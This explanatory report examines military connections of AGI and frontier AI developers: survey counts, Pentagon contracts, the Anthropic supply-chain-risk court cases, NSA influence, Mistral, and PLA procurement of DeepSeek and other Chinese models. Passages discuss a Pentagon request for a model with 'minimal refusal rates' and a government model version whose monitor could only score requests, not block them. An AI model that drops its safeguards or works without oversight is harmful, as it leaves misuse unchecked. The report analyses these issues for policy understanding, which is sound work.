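The six university projects build cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the parts of a mind, such as memory and attention, work together. Their military connections are mostly research grants. The navy used LIDA's predecessor for what the project calls "job distribution", which does not involve choosing targets.

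Cyc and Soar went further towards practical use. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge, in 1984, and Cycorp later used it to help US defence agencies analyse terrorism. Soar dates from 1981, and its spin-off company, SoarTech, advertised military applications heavily on its website. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged most of these applications tactical, meaning they would improve what armed forces already did without changing the balance of power between them.

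The two Chinese projects are harder to assess. Both worked with a military medical academy, and brain research has obvious medical uses. For the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, the evidence was one joint paper. Elsewhere in the survey, joint papers were generally not enough to count two institutions as partners, so the threshold was lower for a military connection than for an ordinary one.

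Academic projects dominate the list partly because of the survey's sources. Six of the eight American university projects had military connections, compared with two of the 45 projects at companies (Soar was at both a university and a company). University scientists routinely name their funders in print, while companies need not publish papers and can keep quiet about their customers. The survey's method was therefore good at finding research grants but much worse at finding sales, which are usually better evidence that an army is using a technology.

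Fitzgerald and colleagues count ten projects with military connections in 2017 but name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. By 2020, three of the ten had become inactive and the two Chinese projects were the only additions, which makes nine. The 2020 list matches this only if Cyc was already counted in 2017, so Cyc must be the missing project.

The institute's summary of the 2020 survey, also by Fitzgerald and colleagues, reports a decrease in projects with military connections, but the fall from ten to nine is too small to show a trend. The three projects that dropped out had stopped altogether, not cut their military ties. One of them, DSO-CA, was the only project in either year that belonged to a defence research agency, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories. It seems to have ended when its leader left.

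### Lead and partner countries

Each project has at most one lead country, where its administrative or operational leadership is based. Partner countries are those where the project has another office or a formal partner institution. Joint papers usually did not count as partnerships, so ACT-R has no partner countries, although its website listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries.

The United States led 32 of the 72 projects. China led five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India two, and 15 other countries one each. Two projects gave no location. Most projects were in the United States or an allied country, and Fitzgerald and colleagues expected this concentration to make international rules easier to agree on.

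The lead country reflects only part of a project's national base, because the rule for choosing it ignores ownership and computing. DeepMind counts as British, although Google could replace its managers. For small projects, the label could also depend on minor evidence. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI programs led by Ben Goertzel, was listed as Chinese in the 2017 survey and Dutch in the 2020 one, partly because the researchers had begun to give more weight to official addresses, such as the one at the bottom of its website.

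China was involved in nine projects, leading five and partnering in four, and the United States was involved in six of those nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this suggested a relationship between the two countries that was "more cooperative than competitive".

The entries for the six shared projects give that reading little support, because none describes an American laboratory and a Chinese one building something together. The six are Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, AIBrain, Graphen, OpenCog and SingularityNET. Baidu and Tencent are Chinese companies that had research offices in California and Seattle. An office in Seattle lets a Chinese company hire American engineers, which is as useful for competing with American companies as for collaborating with them. AIBrain had offices in Palo Alto and Shenzhen, and Graphen seems to have qualified in the same way. Neither had a partner institution.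 Goertzel led OpenCog and SingularityNET.

The three Chinese projects without American involvement were a programmer's GitHub project and the two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both Chinese projects with known military connections were among these three. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they provide little evidence of cooperation between the two countries on military-connected projects, where it would matter most.

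### What the counts left out

The researchers searched only in English, though they read some Chinese and Russian pages through Google Translate. They could easily have missed a project that described itself only in Chinese, or a Chinese acknowledgement of PLA funding. The count of five Chinese projects is therefore probably too low, and the count of two with military connections is even less reliable.

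A bigger omission was most of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that used only deep learning, unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and experts disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. The researchers warned that if it could, the field would look very different from their description.

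The leading general models of 2026 all depend on deep learning. Of the companies now at the front of the field, only OpenAI, Google, Meta, Baidu and Tencent had a project on the 2020 list, and the survey marked the military connections of all five as "unspecified". Most of the nine projects it marked "yes" for military connections were cognitive architectures. Anthropic, DeepSeek and several other leading companies did not exist yet. The researchers checked Alibaba, now one of China's main developers, and found no sign of an AGI project there.

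The totals also count every project equally, whether it was one person's hobby or a laboratory with more than 100 full-time staff. Of the 72 projects, 53 were small or small-medium and only four were large: DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, both in Lausanne. The United States led 44% of all projects but only one of the large ones, while Switzerland led only three projects, two of them large. The list of four was more useful than the list of 72 for judging who will build AGI first, though two of the four were brain simulations that have not produced a leading model.

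### Whether any military was pursuing AGI

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They added that a secret programme was possible but beyond the scope of their work. In its summary, the institute was a little more cautious and reported "no indication" of such a pursuit.

The conclusion is fairly strong for programmes that a government would announce. The European Commission's commitment of about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project was easy to find, and an open military programme on that scale probably would have been too, at least in a country whose news appears in English.

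Finding nothing is much weaker evidence against secret programmes, because a classified laboratory has no reason to register with Crunchbase or speak at an AGI conference, so a survey would probably miss it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone in 2020 thought there was a 20% chance that some military had a secret AGI programme, and that a survey like this one had a 10% chance of detecting such a programme if it existed. Finding nothing should then lower the estimate only from 20% to about 18%. Even with a 50% chance of detection, the estimate would fall only to about 11%.

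Six of the projects active in 2017 were not publicly visible that year, and Fitzgerald and colleagues learned of them only from websites that appeared later. They inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020. That figure is probably too low, since it is based only on projects that eventually became visible. The six from 2017 were all young companies with fewer than about 15 staff, and start-ups eventually have to make themselves known to attract customers. A military programme could stay hidden for decades, so the six provide almost no evidence of how many military programmes were hidden.

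Public military projects can also be hard to recognise as AGI work. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, on brain-like computing and autonomous systems. Neither used the language of AGI, but both might have been early steps towards it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, complained that the Pentagon used "autonomy" for both the free action of a human or an AGI and the ordinary ability to follow complicated rules. A keyword search could therefore miss relevant military work or mistake routine automation for AGI.

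American budget records could not have settled the matter either. According to *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, three programmes account for about 80% of US military funds for basic AI research. Their published costs also cover research unrelated to AI, so even the total for AI is uncertain, and AGI would be a small part of it.

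Fitzgerald and colleagues offer another argument for limited military involvement. Eight of the nine projects with military connections said they aimed to advance knowledge, and no project in the survey gave military advantage as a goal. The researchers inferred that the scientists were setting the direction and the armed forces were only paying. This is plausible for a long-running university project with several funders. But the inference relies on what projects said about themselves, which may be unreliable, since only three of the 45 projects at companies said they wanted to make a profit. The funder's motives may also differ from the scientists'. A navy can pay for a theory of memory because it hopes to use the results in 20 years, even if the professor doesn't share that hope or know about it.

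The survey also looked for armies that were building AGI or paying someone to build it. The 2020 data would not have included an army that was instead waiting for a company to build AGI so that it could buy the product.

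## Contracts, released records and court rulings on Western developers

By the summer of 2025, the American military had begun to buy general-purpose models from companies that hope to turn them into AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues had marked OpenAI and Google "unspecified" for military connections in 2020. Five years later, a press release was enough evidence to change both entries to "yes". Finding out what the work involves requires more detailed records. Contracts list what a company has promised to do, though officials black out much of the text before releasing it. Court cases are the most informative, because each side has to support its account with evidence that the other can challenge.

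### Awards and ceilings

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) wrote that the companies would develop "agentic" tools for combat, intelligence and office work. Such tools carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. Officials commit money in smaller amounts as they order work, and they can stop ordering. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling, according to its June 2025 contract notice. Calling the four agreements an $800 million programme, the sum of their ceilings, would therefore be misleading. Anthropic probably received far less than its $200 million ceiling. The department cancelled the company's contracts in March 2026, eight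 months into a two-year agreement, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting court case.

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. A company's published policy on military customers is weak evidence of what it will sell them two years later.

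In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Noury, a reporter for Military Times, lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the money. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out data centres, so some of the companies may be supplying hardware to run another company's model, but the list alone does not show which.

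Announcements can also come long after the military has started using a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated it as undisputed that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. A search limited to contracts in Anthropic's own name would have dated the connection several months too late.

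### What the companies promised

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract records. It had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The records cover the four agreements of July 2025 and their amendments. The article describes agreements that involve much more than selling software.

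The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to:

- give the department access to their best models and advise it on AI strategy;
- brief officials on how their models perform and what later ones may be able to do;
- hold training seminars and take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises played out in a meeting room;
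- forecast the dangers that the next generation of models might bring.

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

This exchange makes the connection harder to classify. An army that buys the same chatbot as a bank has little influence on how the developer designs it, but the Pentagon hoped this collaboration would help refine the companies' leading models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If it did, military needs would have shaped models that civilians also use, though nothing released so far proves that any model changed as a result.

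Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the contracts use broad words such as "warfighting" and record what the companies promised rather than what they delivered. The Wall Street Journal provided stronger evidence of use in targeting in March 2026, when it reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

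Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI would move closer to operations by placing engineers with the armed forces to help them install and use its system. Some would work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of operation. These engineers could learn a great deal about how officers use a model, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling most of their colleagues.

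### Refusal rates and redactions

One of the released documents contained a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline to do what users ask. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract included this clause. Biddle (2026) gives the evidence on each side in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

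The clause appears in a contract version labelled P00003. In a separate document signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government appear to have agreed to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and somebody then released the wrong draft.

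Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The documents made public so far don't establish whether OpenAI ever agreed.

The government also blacked out descriptions of the work that it added to the contracts over time, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. It blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this does not show that those companies accepted weaker oversight, because OpenAI's is the only contract for classified networks in the release. The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

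### What this means for safety testing

Safety testers often measure refusals by sending a model dangerous requests and counting how many it declines. Their results apply only to the version they tested. A military version may behave differently, and outsiders normally cannot get access to it.

According to the California district court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each request a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A good grade for the public Claude in an index such as the Future of Life Institute's would therefore be weak evidence of how the government's version was protected.

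Government agencies can have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, found that the commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An agency that studies epidemics has to ask about dangerous germs, and an army has to ask about weapons. But a model that seldom refuses officers will also seldom refuse an officer who is breaking the rules, so more depends on human supervision, which the blacked-out oversight section might have described.

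The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before they approve it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests give the Pentagon some protection against a faulty product, but they do not give the public an independent view of whether the Pentagon uses the product acceptably. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the clauses that have the companies forecast the risks of their own models, calling this a conflict of interest. Developers know their unreleased models best, so their forecasts are useful, but they are a poor substitute for an assessment by someone with no financial interest in the models.

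### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

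Amodei's reasons were partly technical. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. A commander could reasonably object to making such a call during an attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable,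 but the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets agencies exclude a supplier's product on security grounds. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

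On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. Noury noted that this was the first time the department had used the label against an American company. The designation is separate from the 1260H list, which covers alleged Chinese military companies.

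Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company was growing more hostile in the press. Two days later, he emailed Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one, according to the National Law Review's analysis for contractors.

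| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts, besides sabotage and malicious functions | Otherwise "subverting" a system | Extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Whether Anthropic's conduct counted | No: openly insisting on contract terms is not covert sabotage | Yes: training Claude not to do certain tasks "manipulates" it |
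| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Much of Lin's reasoning relied on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems, or read what officers type. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that they could no longer trust the company.

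Lin did not accept that a lack of trust was enough. Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years while Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and received only praise for Claude's performance. The department raised a supply-chain risk only after the disagreement became public. Lin concluded that the department had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a fair hearing and skipped legally required steps, such as explaining why milder measures would not work.

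Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but held that motive does not matter under the 2018 law. The law covers what a supplier does to a product, and Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

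The courts disagreed most directly about free speech. Lin relied on the memo's repeated complaints about Anthropic's public statements. Katsas pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. Lin's reading better fits Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance", while Katsas's better explains the timing of the dispute.

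Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the 2018 law, "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so she argued that it should cover only hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. The National Law Review's lawyers share the worry about breadth, and suggest that a software company could count as a risk just because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

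The dissent does not remove the majority's practical concern that Claude might not work as the government wanted. Katsas raised this concern during the hearing in May, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can inspect a trained model and list everything it will refuse to do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But the same uncertainty applies to every model the Pentagon has bought from Anthropic's competitors, so it does not explain why the department designated only Anthropic.

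Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, backed Anthropic in an October filing, which MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises. They noted that Hegseth announced the decision four days before making the formal finding that was supposed to justify it. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

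The case is still open. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations. Congress might change the law before the case ends. By late July a defence bill contained language that would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an eyewitness report of the California hearing.

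### Who controls a model's limits

A developer can try to limit military use in several ways, and the Anthropic case tested most of them. The simplest is a contract term, such as Anthropic's two prohibitions. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, a news report or the department itself. This is also why Amodei could not say how the military had used Claude in Iran.

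Training is a stronger limit, because a model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it on a classified network too. But the D.C. Circuit treated this kind of limit as manipulation. If that ruling stands, a developer's most enforceable safeguard also exposes it most to a designation. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could in principle use the same argument against any of them.

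Anthropic had the most control before it delivered a model, when it could decline to sell and decide how to train the next version. Armed forces that want the newest model have to return to the developer, so the developer regains some influence with each generation. How much it regains depends on whether other companies sell something similar. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic, and soon reached agreements with Google and xAI. When several companies offer similar models, one company's refusal affects who supplies the military more than it affects what the military can do.

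The Pentagon, too, depended to some degree on Anthropic. It gave itself six months to remove Claude and kept using it in the Iran war after the ban. In April, several agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

The government's greatest leverage was the threat to the rest of Anthropic's business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, because other companies that worked for the government might drop Claude too. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The contract itself was worth at most $200 million over two years, which mattered little to a company of its size. Anthropic survived this easily, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in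 November, but a smaller developer with the same principles might have given in.

OpenAI says its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it punished another company for demanding. The wording may explain the difference. For instance, a clause that forbids only *unlawful* surveillance would add no restriction to a contract that allows "all lawful uses". Amodei privately dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he runs a competitor and was writing to employees hours after losing the Pentagon's business. Outsiders would need the unredacted contract to judge the safeguards.

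### The NSA's request to pause research

A military body can also influence a developer without buying anything. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

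VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. The article also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

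In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. They justified this kind of testing as a way to give defenders time to act, and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

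The companies have confirmed close consultation, but the request to pause and the NSA's wider role have been reported only by the press, largely from unnamed sources. If those reports are right, a Defense Department agency can influence what research a private developer pursues and when it releases a model, and no contract database would show it. The NSA may have wanted only to protect the public. But it also breaks codes, so a foreign government reading the reports could not tell whether the agency wanted to stop the research or to use it.

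### European developers

Most public information about European developers' military ties comes from announcements. In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral. It gives the armed forces, and public research bodies linked to the ministry, access to Mistral's models, software and services, with the systems running on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so, like the ceiling on an American contract, it does not show how much the ministry has bought.

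Mistral's nationality is much of its appeal to France. French forces that relied on Claude or GPT could lose a model because of a decision in Washington, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, so the French army could have downloaded them without asking, but a contract shows that it also wanted the company's help.

In February 2025, Mistral and Helsing, a German company that makes military software and drones, announced a partnership. Its aim is to develop models that combine images, language and action, so that military vehicles and aircraft can interpret their surroundings and communicate with their operators. Because both parties are companies, a search of government contracts could miss the partnership.

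## Procurement notices, research papers and blacklists on Chinese developers

China has no equivalent of the Anthropic lawsuit or The Intercept's contract records, so outsiders who want to know whether a Chinese developer works with the PLA have to rely on PLA purchasing notices, papers by PLA researchers, and US government blacklists. The notices are probably the best of these sources, because the PLA publishes them to find suppliers rather than to impress or accuse anyone.

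### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian organisations and the PLA. Its forerunner dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007 and Xi Jinping expanded it. Xi wants more of the help to go from technology companies and universities to the PLA, and wants private firms to compete with the state-owned companies that have long dominated arms production. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) note in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that officials now use the term less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

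People disagree about how far the policy reaches. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned American companies that the developers of the models they use increasingly "answer to Beijing". On this view, any successful Chinese model is available to the PLA sooner or later, largely regardless of what its developer wants.

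McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, writing that Beijing's attempts to open up arms procurement have had mixed success and that private companies still face high barriers, especially for major weapons. More private firms now win military contracts, but China's technology sector also grew enormously over the same years, so the policy may not be the cause. Chinese officials studied American practice when they designed the policy, and the Pentagon also buys from civilian technology companies.

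The cautious view fits the evidence better, since a policy mainly shows what a government wants. A Chinese company with no military ties today might be unable to refuse the army in the future, and no purchasing record can show whether it could.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 that announced the winners of AI-related PLA contracts. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. At least 3,789 organisations had bid and 1,560 had won at least one contract. They then looked up the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts and sorted them into three groups.

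| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total value, where published | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

(The 410 is an estimate from the average value and the share of contracts without a price.)

Almost three-quarters of these suppliers were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, so the PLA is buying from far more than its traditional suppliers. But the state-owned companies received 63% of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, home of the two Chinese projects that the 2020 survey marked as military-linked, won 92 contracts through its institutes. CETC, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, won 90.

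Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 with a published price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%, apparently by mistake).

The "other companies" column may be unreliable because it depends on what companies disclose about their owners. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts in the column, with 20. The speech-recognition company iFlytek sold its shares in the firm in 2021, but iFlytek executives turned out to be behind the new owners. Another firm in the column, Sichuan Tengden, sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. A former fighter-jet designer from a state-owned institute founded Tengden, and two provincial-level governments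 invested heavily in it.

Few of these suppliers are trying to build AGI. McFaul and colleagues counted anything that supports AI or autonomy, including drones, simulators, logistics systems and virtual reality. Only five of the 338 suppliers had their headquarters in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. This is weak evidence that the leading developers were not regular PLA contractors in those years, because the researchers did not categorise the roughly 1,200 organisations that had won only one contract, and their data excludes classified purchases.

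CSET's follow-up, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, in which PLA units described systems they wanted for command, intelligence, targeting and related work. The requests contain more technical detail than award notices, but they are weaker evidence of capability because they show only that a unit wanted a system, not that anyone agreed to supply it. Neither kind of document shows that the system was delivered or works.

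### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Some requests name the model the army wants. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the total.

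In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for help with controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, with propaganda and "psychological attack", and with a training range for cyber operations. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms company, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that it said could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres per hour.

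By 2026 the army was asking for other developers' models too. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the procurement records in the House committees' report. A May 2026 notice required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. An October 2024 notice was for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. Another was for DeepSeek or Qwen to help doctors write medical records.

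Contractors can install and adapt DeepSeek's open-weight models for the army without contacting the company, so DeepSeek may not have been involved in any of this. The Jamestown Foundation found that private contractors had won most of the DeepSeek work. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds its computing systems mainly around Huawei's chips.

American businesses use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food-delivery company, said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can likewise build products on Qwen without Alibaba's help.

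A private model can end up in foreign military research without its developer's consent. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers in China had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Military use of a model therefore does not by itself show that its developer works for the PLA, whether that developer is OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

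Complaints about DeepSeek from PLA researchers also suggest that they are working with the public versions. Experts at an army academy found R1 too big for small drones and similar platforms. V3 was more suitable but sometimes produced unstable or risky advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Anyone can download both models. A developer working closely with the army would probably have supplied a better-adapted model, although the academy's researchers might not have known about it.

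A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The quoted statement included no evidence, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Officials may have secret intelligence that supports the claim, but the published tenders support only the weaker claim that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models.

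The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the bureau had a line of contact, but they did not say what anyone had discussed. The visits could have been for a sales meeting, an inspection or a joint project. They are still more direct evidence than a tender that names GLM, because Zhipu had to let the visitors in, while a buyer can name GLM without Zhipu's involvement.

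### Tracing military ties through research papers

Papers can reveal ties that don't appear in contract notices. Investigators usually start with a paper's acknowledgements, its authors and their institutions, then compare the institutions with a list of those known to do military work. For China, such lists usually include the PLA's universities and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", public universities that do a great deal of weapons research.

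One of the papers that the Jamestown Foundation cites, presented in 2025 by Li Wei and three co-authors, discusses how DeepSeek's model could improve military command. They gave their affiliation as a college of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. That is enough to show that military researchers were studying DeepSeek for command.

Investigators could easily infer too much from the same paper. A program that searches for documents containing both "DeepSeek" and the name of a military university would report a link between the two, although no author listed DeepSeek as an affiliation. An investigator might next look for Li Wei's other papers to find civilian collaborators. Li Wei is one of the most common names in China when written in Roman letters, so the search would return papers by many unrelated people.

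The Jamestown Foundation also cites a paper on drone swarms in the journal of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the Seven Sons. Someone searching carelessly could mistake the publisher for an author's employer.

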